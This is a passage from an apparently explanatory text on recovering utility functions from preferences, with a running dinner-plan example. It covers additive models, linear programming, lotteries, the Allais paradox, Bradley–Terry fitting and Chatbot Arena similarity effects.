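To learn more than the order, an observer must assume something about the form of the utility function. Observers usually assume it is additive, a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. Let g be the utility Ana gains from good food, c the utility she loses by deciding and o the utility she loses by offending Ben, and set the utility of X to 0. Her ranking still requires only that she values good food (g > 0), dislikes deciding (c > 0) and dislikes offending Ben more than she values good food (o > g).

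Any three numbers that meet these conditions reproduce her ranking. They can still disagree about a new plan. In plan V, the group votes and the good restaurant wins, but only after Ana has openly spoken against Ben's diner and offended him. Here are two functions that fit the original four plans:

| Plan | Utility | g = 1, c = 0.5, o = 2 | g = 1, c = 10, o = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | g | 1 | 1 |
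| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | −c | −0.5 | −10 |
| Z | g − c − o | −1.5 | −11 |
| V | g − o | −1 | −1 |

The first function puts Y above V, and the second puts V above Y. In general, V is better than Y exactly when c is larger than o − g. Ana's ranking doesn't determine whether it is, but it does determine how V compares with the other plans. V must be worse than W and X, because offending Ben lowers utility more than good food raises it, and better than Z, because Ana doesn't have to decide.

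Those conclusions depend on additivity, which may not hold. In the original plans, Ben takes offence only in Z, where Ana also makes the decision, so o might partly reflect her guilt at having offended him by her own choice. If so, his offence would lower her utility less in V, where the group decides, and V could even be better than X.

Corrente, Greco and colleagues use cars to illustrate the same problem in *Robust Ordinal Regression*. A car with a high top speed usually accelerates well too, so the two features together may add less to its appeal than the sum of what each adds alone. Speed and a low price together may add more than the sum. One remedy is to keep the sum and add bonuses or penalties for particular combinations. Ana's function could include a penalty that applies only when she decides and Ben takes offence. But each extra term adds another unknown, and her ranking of four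 plans is already insufficient to determine three unknowns.

### Finding additive utilities by linear programming

With three yes-or-no attributes, an observer can work out the conditions by hand. *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (Siskos and Jacquet-Lagrèze, 1982) introduced UTA, a method for larger problems whose name comes from the French for "additive utilities". The agent ranks a set of reference options, and a computer searches for an additive function that reproduces the ranking.

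An attribute such as price can take many values, so the analyst divides its range into intervals and assumes that the attribute's contribution to utility changes at a steady rate within each. The unknowns are how much utility rises across each interval. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses this form, in which an option's total utility is a weighted sum of known quantities with non-negative weights. Each comparison the agent makes becomes a linear inequality in the weights. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity subject to such inequalities, can find a solution.

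In Corrente and colleagues' version, the worst level of each attribute contributes 0 and the contributions of the best levels sum to 1. If the agent strictly prefers a to b, the program requires U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε, and if she is indifferent, it requires U(a) = U(b). It then makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, at least one additive function fits the ranking.

For Ana, the best levels are good food, someone else deciding, and Ben taking no offence, so g + c + o = 1. Her ranking requires g ≥ ε, c ≥ ε and o − g ≥ ε. The first and third constraints make o at least 2ε, so the three numbers add up to at least 4ε. Their sum is 1, so the largest possible ε is 1/4. The solution is g = 0.25, c = 0.25 and o = 0.5, which gives W, X, Y and Z utilities of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

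Plan V also comes out at 0.5, the same as Y, though Ana has given no sign that she is indifferent between them. The tie comes from the method, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible and so spaces her four plans evenly. A different rule for choosing among the functions that fit would have broken the tie.

If no positive ε exists, the analyst can divide some attributes into more intervals, which lets their contributions take more complicated shapes. This would not help with Ana's yes-or-no attributes, which have no intermediate levels. The analyst can also accept a function that contradicts a few of the agent's comparisons, which makes sense if some of the agent's answers were mistakes.

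*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) identifies UTA's main drawback as the one that plan V exposes: the agent's answers don't determine a unique function. Robust ordinal regression deals with this by keeping every function that fits. It sorts conclusions into two kinds:

- a is necessarily at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every function that fits.
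- a is possibly at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one function that fits.

The computer can check whether X is necessarily at least as good as V without listing the functions, of which there are usually infinitely many. It adds the opposite requirement, U(V) ≥ U(X) + ε, and looks for a solution with a positive ε. There isn't one, because V can beat X only if g exceeds o. For Y and V, it finds solutions whichever plan is required to be better. An assistant using this method would avoid V if X was available, but would have to ask Ana before choosing between V and Y.

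The necessary ranking is transitive but can be incomplete, so this approach may give no recommendation when the agent has said little. Corrente and colleagues describe an extension called GRIP that also accepts answers about which of two preferences is more intense. Suppose Ana says that she prefers X to Y more strongly than she prefers Y to Z. The first gap is c and the second is o − g, so c > o − g, and this one answer is enough to show that V must be better than Y. But giving it requires more of her than ranking plans does. She may know that she would rather not decide and would rather not offend Ben, but have no clear sense of which preference is stronger.

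### Working from general statements

Ana could also state general preferences, such as "good food is better, other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*). *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) gives a method for turning such statements into utilities when every attribute is either present or absent. One statement covers many pairs of outcomes. With three attributes, Ana's statement about food covers four pairs, one for each combination of who decides and whether Ben takes offence.

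Their method draws a graph in which each possible outcome is a point. An arrow runs from one outcome to another if some statement makes the first better. By following arrows, a computer can find preferences that no single statement contains. If the arrows form a loop, the statements contradict each other. Otherwise it can assign utilities, and McGeachie and Doyle give four ways to do so:

- the length of the longest path of arrows leading out of the outcome
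- the number of outcomes that can be reached from it
- the length of the longest path in the whole graph, minus the length of the longest path leading into the outcome
- its position in a list that places every outcome above those its arrows lead to

All four functions are consistent with every statement, but they can order pairs differently when the statements don't determine the order. In one of McGeachie and Doyle's examples, the agent has said nothing about one outcome. The first method gives that outcome the lowest utility in the set, and the third gives it the joint highest.

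The same thing happens with Ana's dinners. Suppose that, other things being equal, she says she prefers good food, not having to decide, and Ben not taking offence, and that she would rather have mediocre food than offend him. Her three attributes allow eight outcomes. The longest paths out of Y and V both have two arrows, so the first method ranks them equal. But following the arrows from Y leads to only two other outcomes, and following them from V leads to three, so the second method ranks V above Y. Ana hasn't expressed any preference between them. The second method favours V because more outcomes happen to be worse than V.

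Statements of this kind require weaker assumptions than additivity does. Under "good food is better, other things being equal", good food can matter a lot after a vote and hardly at all when Ana picks, as long as it is always an improvement. But calculating path lengths can take exponentially long, because N attributes give 2ᴺ possible outcomes, and McGeachie and Doyle show that as few as N rules can put all of them in a single line. To reduce the computation, they divide the attributes into groups whose preferences don't depend on one another, build a smaller utility function for each group, and then combine these functions.

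### Measuring the gaps with lotteries

A ranking usually leaves a range of possible values because it gives inequalities. Indifference gives equations, which can narrow that range to a point. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that a finite number of questions about indifference can identify the additive utilities of two people at once, even when their answers are anonymous. But Ana has only a few dinners to compare, and she may not be indifferent between any of them. An observer can solve this by using lotteries and adjusting the probabilities until she is indifferent.

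In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences over lotteries determine a cardinal utility function. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state their four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other two hold for any lotteries L, M and N:

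- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when (1 − p)L + pN ≽ (1 − p)M + pN, for any probability p below 1.

In the last axiom, (1 − p)L + pN means a lottery that leads to L with probability 1 − p and to N with probability p. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh justify the axiom with a coin toss. The agent chooses between L and M, but gets N instead if the coin lands heads. Her choice matters only if the coin lands tails, so she should choose whichever of L and M she prefers.

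The argument assumes that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh build this assumption into their definition of a lottery, while the lecture notes *Risk* list it as a fifth axiom, called reduction. Under this assumption, the agent doesn't care how many draws it takes to reach an outcome or in what order they happen.

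If the axioms hold, an observer can measure utilities in the same way as for the traveller choosing between cities. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the observer finds a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent ranks equal to it. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists.

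The traveller example assumed that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, but this follows from the axioms. Suppose a lottery gives Ana an even chance of x and y, whose utilities are 0.6 and 0.5. By independence, she is just as happy if we replace x with a 60% chance of the best outcome and y with a 50% chance of it, with the worst outcome otherwise. This leaves a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55% chance of the best. The same substitution turns any lottery into a gamble of this kind, and she prefers whichever gamble gives the higher chance of the best outcome.

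Only the end points of the scale remain arbitrary, so if u is one such function, all the others have the form au + b, where a is positive. Cubing the utilities preserves the ranking but would produce the wrong preferences over lotteries.

### The calculation for Ana's dinners

Set W to 1 and Z to 0. Suppose Ana is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of W and a 40% chance of Z. She is also indifferent between Y for certain and an even chance of W or Z. The utilities of X and Y are then 0.6 and 0.5. An additive function also needs a baseline b, the utility of a dinner with mediocre food where the group decides and Ben is content. That gives four equations:

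- X: b = 0.6
- W: b + g = 1, so g = 0.4
- Y: b − c = 0.5, so c = 0.1
- Z: b + g − c − o = 0, so o = 0.9

Offending Ben therefore lowers Ana's utility nine times as much as deciding does, and by more than twice as much as good food raises it. Her ranking alone was also consistent with the second function in the table, in which deciding lowers her utility five times as much as offending Ben does. With these new numbers, V has a utility of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, well below Y's.

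But the prediction about V assumes additivity, which the calculation hasn't tested. There are four utilities and four unknowns, so the equations would have had a solution whatever probabilities Ana had given. Suppose only 0.3 of the 0.9 is for the offence itself, and the other 0.6 is a penalty that applies only when Ana offends Ben by her own decision. This function also fits all four plans, but it gives V a utility of 0.7 and ranks it above both X and Y. Measuring the utility of V directly would distinguish the two functions.

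The numbers reflect Ana's attitude to gambles as well as to dinners. If Ana dislikes risk, she will want a high chance of W before she gives up a guaranteed X, so X will get a high utility. HET Website's *The Early Debates* warns that it is misleading to treat such utilities as a measure of preference in general. An observer can use the 0.4 gain from good food to work out which risks Ana would take to get it, but can't conclude that good food would please her four times as much as escaping the decision would.

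### When people violate independence

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who first published it in 1953. As Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, present it, an agent makes two choices between prizes in millions of francs. The first is between p₁ and q₁, and the second between p₂ and q₂:

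- p₁: 100 for certain
- q₁: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing
- p₂: an 11% chance of 100 and an 89% chance of nothing
- q₂: a 10% chance of 500 and a 90% chance of nothing

Allais thought it reasonable to choose p₁ and then q₂. No utility function allows this combination if the agent maximises expected utility. Preferring p₁ to q₁ means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

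Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides and adding 0.89u(0) gives

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0)

which means that she prefers p₂ to q₂. The conflict is easier to see if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 decides the prizes:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options. Without it, the two choices are identical. So by the coin-toss argument, the agent should choose p both times or q both times.

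Allais had two reasons for disagreeing. First, he thought a certain 100 million was worth taking even when the alternative carried only a tiny risk of nothing. In the second choice neither option is safe, so the agent might as well try for the larger prize. Second, he thought the same 1% chance of nothing had a different effect in each choice. In q₁ it is the only chance of nothing, while in q₂ it raises an 89% chance of nothing to 90%. Later economists mostly used the example as evidence of how people do choose, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that Allais meant it as an argument about how to choose reasonably.

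One way to defend independence is to treat the zeros as different outcomes. Someone who gets nothing from q₁ will regret giving up a certain fortune, while someone who gets nothing from q₂ would probably have got nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are separate outcomes, the choices no longer conflict. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that on this view "no longer is zero the same as zero", and redescribing outcomes in this way raises the same problem as it did for the mango in the fruit basket.

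Baccelli and Mongin add that the redescription is incomplete. If one of the first ten balls comes up, someone who chose p₁ has missed out on 500 million and might regret that too. Whether the choices still make sense depends on how the different regrets balance. Baccelli and Mongin applied formal theories of regret and disappointment and found that a theory could preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

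In practice, an observer could mismeasure Ana's utilities if she gives sure outcomes special weight, because every question in the construction compares a sure dinner with a gamble. A second question that compares two gambles can check for this. If X is as good as a 60% chance of W with Z otherwise, then by independence an even chance of X or Z is as good as a 30% chance of W with Z otherwise. If Ana is instead indifferent at 25%, her second answer implies a utility of 0.5 for X, while her first implies 0.6. The observer then has to decide how much weight certainty should have before treating either number as her utility for X.

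Sen's example of Dr Chang raises a different problem, which has more to do with responsibility. Dr Chang can give medicine to only one of two sick children and would rather draw lots than decide which. Let A be the outcome in which the first child gets the medicine and B the outcome in which the second does. Dr Chang strictly prefers an even chance of A or B to either one for certain. Expected utility rules this out, because the average of two numbers can't be larger than both. Independence rules it out directly, because if A is at least as good as B, an even chance of A or B can't be better than A for certain.

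The usual reply is that the description of each outcome should include whether Dr Chang denied a child the medicine. If Dr Chang decides who gets it, Dr Chang has denied it to the other child, whereas if they draw lots, nobody has chosen to deny it to either child. Dr Chang might assign a utility of 1 to either child getting the medicine through a draw and 0.8 to either child getting it through a decision. Drawing lots is then worth 1 and deciding is worth 0.8, so preferring to draw lots is consistent with all four axioms.

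This reply is more convincing than the one about regret. Whether someone decided against a child is a fact about what happened, and who decided recurs as a feature of other choices, including Ana's. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the axioms require the agent to have preferences over every lottery of outcomes, including one that leads for certain to "the first child gets the medicine through a fair draw". No such plan exists, because a draw that always favours the first child isn't fair. As with Maurice's impossible choice, the observer can only ask the agent about it.

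The example also casts doubt on the measurements of Ana's utilities. In the gamble between W and Z, a draw decides which dinner happens. If Ana ends up with Z, she might feel that the draw was responsible and that she only carried it out, and Ben might be less offended. The Z in the gamble would then be better than the Z she ranked. Suppose its utility is 0.2, where the original Z has utility 0. X is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Y is worth 0.6. Recalculating gives g = 0.32, c = 0.08 and o = 0.92. These changes are modest, but the observer could not detect the error from Ana's stated probabilities. The observer has to specify what the draw decides and what Ana still does herself, and ask whether she would feel differently about Z if the draw chose it.

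### Recovering the numbers from finitely many answers

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's preferences over every lottery, but a real observer has only finitely many answers. The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient for estimates to converge to the utility function as the answers accumulate.

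Their counterexample works even when the observer has every preference right. In a version adapted to Ana, the first estimate for W, X, Y and Z might be 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Later estimates move closer to 0.5, so that the hundredth is 0.505, 0.501, 0.5 and 0.495. Each set of numbers represents the same preferences over lotteries, so it fits every answer she could give. But the estimates converge on 0.5 for everything, which represents an agent who doesn't care what happens. Chambers and colleagues show that this can happen even if the analyst requires every estimate to have the same overall size, because adding a large constant can keep the size fixed while the differences shrink.

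Fixing the two ends of the scale solves this problem, but it requires knowing which outcomes are worst and best. Chambers and colleagues therefore study lotteries over amounts of money, assuming that more is better. They give the smallest amount a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. To find the utility of an amount in between, they consider a lottery that pays either the largest amount or the smallest. The utility is the chance of the largest amount at which the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as getting the amount in between for certain, as in the construction for Ana. Only one chance makes the two equally good, so as the estimated preferences approach the true ones, the estimated chance must approach the true one. Chambers and colleagues prove the same result for several theories that relax expected utility, including some in which the agent is unsure of the probabilities.

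The estimated preferences may still not approach the true ones. An earlier paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), addresses this with a condition called local strictness, which requires that near any two options where the first is at least as good as the second, there are two where the first is strictly better. This excludes complete indifference, which is compatible with any choices because an indifferent agent might pick anything.

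In the setting with money, the test questions must also include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually compare every pair of these tested options. The agent's preferences must be continuous, and she must never prefer an option that is worse in every respect. This last requirement lets the observer infer her preferences about untested options. If she prefers one tested option to another, she must also prefer anything better than the first to anything worse than the second.

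Ana's dinners don't meet these conditions. An observer can assume that she prefers more money, but not whether she likes or dislikes deciding, because some people enjoy it. There is also no continuous range between a vote and a decision by Ana. Her case is still manageable because she has only four dinners and has already said which is best and which is worst. To measure X, the observer can ask whether she prefers it to an even chance of W or Z. She does, so the observer next offers a 75% chance of W, which she prefers to X. The third offer is 62.5%, halfway between the two. Each answer halves the range in which the utility of X can lie, so after seven answers the range is less than 0.01 wide, as long as she makes no mistakes.

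## Fitting a utility function to inconsistent comparisons

Suppose Ana makes a mistake on the first of those seven questions and says she would rather have an even chance of W or Z than X. The observer concludes that X has a utility below 0.5 and from then on asks only about lower values. Even if her other six answers are correct, the estimate ends up just under 0.5, although the true utility is 0.6. Linear programming can't handle such a mistake either, because no positive ε is possible when one answer contradicts the others.

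People contradict themselves, and sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. To use such answers, an observer needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each answer for any set of utilities. The observer can then look for the utilities that make Ana's actual answers most probable.

### Turning errors into probabilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. Each time Ana compares A with B, she forms an impression of each, equal to its utility plus a random error, and picks whichever impression is higher. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the difference between her two impressions is also normal, with mean u(A) − u(B) and standard deviation σ√2. She picks A when the difference is positive, so

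P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The Bradley–Terry model is more common today. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It makes the log-odds of preferring A to B equal to the difference in utility:

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = u(A) − u(B)

If π(A) stands for e raised to the power u(A), this is the same as P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

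Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the ways of deriving it. One way keeps Thurstone's account but gives the errors a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability that Ana's impression of A falls below t is then exp(−π(A)e⁻ᵗ). To find the probability that she picks A, we add up, over every t, the chance that her impression of A is t and her impression of B is lower:

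P(A over B) = ∫ π(A)e⁻ᵗ exp(−π(A)e⁻ᵗ) exp(−π(B)e⁻ᵗ) dt

Substituting z = e⁻ᵗ turns this into the integral of π(A) exp(−(π(A) + π(B))z) over positive z, which equals π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). The choice between the two distributions can be interpreted as an assumption about how stimuli form an impression. If the impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal, whereas it typically approaches the Gumbel if the strongest stimulus alone determines the impression.

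Another derivation starts by requiring that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If π(A) is the odds of A over any fixed reference item r, then the odds of A over B are π(A)/π(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. Hamilton and colleagues report that the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models usually give very similar results in practice.

### Finding the utilities and fixing their scale

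Let n(A, B) be the number of times Ana picked A over B. The observer chooses the utilities that maximise the log-likelihood

ℓ(u) = Σ n(A, B) log P(A over B)

where the sum includes every pair in both orders. Under Bradley–Terry, the best utilities make each item's expected number of wins equal to the number it actually won. The fit therefore depends only on how often Ana compared each pair and how many comparisons each item won in total.

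This method fails when the agent is perfectly consistent. If Ana picks W every time, a higher utility for W always makes her answers more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, Ana must at least once have preferred something in each group to something in the other. An analyst can also add a penalty for large utilities, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) do in *Distributional Preference Learning*. But for a consistent agent, the size of the gaps between utilities then depends on the penalty.

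The comparisons must also connect the items. If Ana only compares W with X, and Y with Z, her comparisons don't determine the gap in utility between the two pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of how well a set of comparisons connects the items being ranked. In their simulations, poorly connected comparisons reliably led to inaccurate rankings, and well-connected ones sometimes did too.

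Only differences in utility affect the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts often make the utilities sum to zero, while *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* (2022) makes the weights π sum to 1. Doubling both the utilities and the size of the errors leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine the scale. Bradley–Terry sets the unit by fixing the size of the errors, and each unit of difference in utility then multiplies the odds of picking the better item by e, about 2.7. When two items are one unit apart, Ana picks the better one 73% of the time.

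### From pairs to full rankings

Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom extends the model to larger menus. The probability of choosing an item from a menu is its weight π divided by the total weight of all items on the menu. The odds of choosing one item over another therefore do not depend on what else is on the menu. The guest who leaves the last mango violates this axiom, because adding a second mango changes her odds of taking a mango rather than an apple.

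The Plackett–Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of such choices. Ana chooses her favourite from the whole menu, then her favourite from what remains, and so on. If W, X, Y and Z have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the probability that she ranks them in that order is

8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.20

This is the most probable of the 24 possible rankings, yet she would produce it only one time in five. A single ranking is also consistent, so utilities fitted to it alone grow without limit. The observer needs either several rankings or a penalty on large utilities.

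### An example with three items

Suppose Ana picks A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and a utility gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The odds multiply, so the model predicts that she will pick A over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 91%.

With few answers, she might pick A over C only 70% of the time by chance. If the true rate were 90%, she would pick A in 7 or fewer of 10 answers about 7% of the time, but in 14 or fewer of 20 only about 1% of the time.

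If the 70% persists over many more answers, it rules out Bradley–Terry and every other model in which each item has one utility and Ana's chance of picking the better item rises with the utility gap. The gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and C, so under any such model she must pick A over C at least 75% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. A persistent 80% would satisfy it, and errors with more extreme values than Bradley–Terry assumes could explain that figure.

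Correlated errors don't explain the 70% either, if they are normal and behave the same way in every comparison. The error in comparing A with C is the sum of the errors in comparing A with B and B with C, so its standard deviation is at most the sum of theirs. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The ratio of gap to standard deviation determines the percentage, and for A and C this ratio is therefore at least as high as the lower of the other two.

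But 70% is easy to explain if Ana switches between several consistent rankings. C can beat A only in a ranking where B beats A or C beats B, and each of these happens 25% of the time. So A has to beat C in at least half of her answers, which 70% satisfies.

### Frequencies and strength of preference

In the previous section, the utility gaps between W, X, Y and Z came from the risks Ana would accept. Here they come from how often her answers vary. Neither theory requires the two sets of gaps to agree, but if her comparisons gave the same ratio as her lotteries, 4 to 1 to 5, each method would support the other.

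An observer who reads the fitted gaps as strength of preference must assume that Ana's answers vary only because two options are close in utility, and that her errors are equally large for every pair. Both assumptions can easily fail. Ana would always choose the same dinner for one euro less, so the fitted gap between the two prices is very large, although she hardly cares about the euro. If she wavers between two plans because they are hard to compare, the model assigns them almost equal utilities.

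The observer must also assume something about how the errors are distributed. *Time will tell* (2018) points out that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without such an assumption. Suppose that, for Ana, A is slightly better than B on three days out of four and far worse on the fourth. She picks A 75% of the time, even though A's average utility is lower than B's. The paper proposes also using response times. People tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better, so response times give some indication of how much the options differ in utility. Under certain conditions, they can replace assumptions about the errors.

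### Cycles

Random errors can make consistent preferences look circular, but some people's preferences really are circular. Suppose someone prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. No utility function fits all three preferences, so the observer has to choose an approximation.

One approach is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest of the agent's preferences. Here, three rankings each reverse just one: vanilla, chocolate, mint; chocolate, mint, vanilla; and mint, vanilla, chocolate. The preferences give no reason to choose one over the others. The approach also becomes slow when there are many options. An observer can check all 24 rankings of four dinners, but twenty dinners have more than 2 × 10¹⁸. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is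 NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) shows that combining several people's rankings in this way (Kemeny's rule) is also NP-hard, even for three people. The problem is still NP-hard when the data contain one preference for every pair, but Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note in *Tournament Ranking* that fast methods can then get as close to the best ranking as the analyst likes.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, propose a method that is much easier to compute. It needs a number Y(i, j) for how strongly the agent prefers i to j, with Y(j, i) = −Y(i, j). The Hodge decomposition splits these numbers into differences between utilities and a remainder that runs in circles. To find the utilities, it minimises

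Σ (u(i) − u(j) − Y(i, j))²

over all the pairs that the agent compared. This is an ordinary least-squares problem.

If all three ice cream preferences have strength 1, they are entirely circular, and the three flavours get equal utility. If instead the agent prefers vanilla to chocolate by 4, chocolate to mint by 4, and mint to vanilla by 1, the strengths around the circle add up to 9, so the circular part is 3 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves vanilla 1 above chocolate and chocolate 1 above mint, which gives vanilla, chocolate and mint utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The squared strengths add up to 33, and these utilities account for only 6 of that. The circular part is large because the first two preferences imply that the agent should prefer vanilla to mint by 8, but it prefers mint by 1.

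Jiang and colleagues judge how reliable the ranking is by the size of the remainder. They divide the remainder into cycles among three options and longer cycles that can't be built from those. If most of it comes from three-option cycles, the ranking may be reliable for options that are far apart in the ranking but unreliable for neighbours. Their example is gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second three foods to the first three.

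The better approach depends on what the observer wants to do. Someone who has to place a single order could use any of the three rankings, since each keeps two of the three preferences. But an observer who reports one as the agent's ranking attributes to the agent a preference it didn't express. The Hodge decomposition avoids an arbitrary choice, but it turns three definite preferences into indifference. Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles need not be mistakes, because a person who uses several criteria can produce them. The observer should therefore look for such criteria before discarding the cycle.

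Bradley–Terry also gives the three flavours equal utility, but it doesn't produce a certificate. Each flavour wins one comparison and loses one, and the fit depends only on the total wins. Reversing all three preferences would not change the fit, so an observer who reports only the fitted utilities won't notice the cycle.

In a small experiment, a blogger trained a neural network to assign utilities to the items of a list from pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. When the comparisons were consistent, the network learned the correct order, with roughly equal gaps between utilities. It also learned the order when 10% of the answers were random. When some preferences formed a loop, it still produced a reasonable approximation, but the utilities of items near the loop were closer together, as expected, since the loop gives those items similar numbers of wins. The equal gaps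 mean less than they appear to, because larger gaps always fit consistent answers better, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops.

One reader objected that a table with one utility per item would have worked as well for such a short list. The blogger agreed that the network was overkill here, but replied that it could use similarities between items to estimate utilities for new ones, which a table can't do. The experiment didn't test whether the network could do this.

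### What the fit means when the model is wrong

Real answers rarely follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the choice of pairs changes the utilities that the fit approaches. If the model were correct, that choice would affect only how quickly the estimates improve.

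The percentages from the example with three items show how much. Ana picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The number of comparisons between A and C varies, while her answers stay the same:

| Comparisons of A with C | Fitted gap between A and C | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 75% | 90% |
| As many as for each other pair | 1.33 | 66% | 79% |
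| Ten times as many | 0.91 | 61% | 71% |

More data makes these estimates more stable, but it doesn't make them correct. Pukdee and colleagues simulated answers from known utilities, then altered the answer probabilities so that no utilities could reproduce them but the best-fitting utilities stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data, even though the fitted utilities had moved close to the same values in both cases.

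The Bradley–Terry model suits data in which the preferred and rejected items come from independent sources, but it may not suit data in which someone made the preferred item by editing the rejected one.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by a Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one score per model is enough, using 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They allowed the score gap to count for more or less depending on how two models were related:

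log-odds of i over j = k × (u(i) − u(j))

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for the others, leaving out ties. The estimate was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. All three 95% intervals were above 1. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models.

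Gérard Debreu described the cause in 1960. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so a listener can reliably say which is better, but comparing either one with a different kind of music is a matter of taste. In Thurstone's terms, the errors for two similar items are correlated and largely cancel out when Ana compares them. If the errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the errors for similar models.

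The size of the effect depends partly on how the analysis treats ties, which were more common between related models. Counting ties reduced the figure for versions from 1.37 to 1.21 and changed the other two only slightly. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these figures differed clearly from 1, but the set was too small to show that each one did.

This matters more for the gaps between utilities than for their ranking. Correcting the scores for similarity hardly changed the order of the models, because about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. But similarity can distort the gaps. Suppose Ana can book the same table at 7:00 or 7:15, and nearly always picks 7:00. Bradley–Terry then assigns the two bookings very different utilities, although they are almost the same to her.

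Luce's axiom says that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on which other answers are available. Votes between two answers can't test this, so Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among three. When a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated answer of similar quality, it took votes mainly from the answer it resembled. The log-odds of choosing the remaining answer over the copied one rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual questions, the rise was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. Part of the 0.10 rise may therefore come from related models doing well and badly on the same questions, which can happen even if every choice obeys the axiom.

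### Several rankings in one agent

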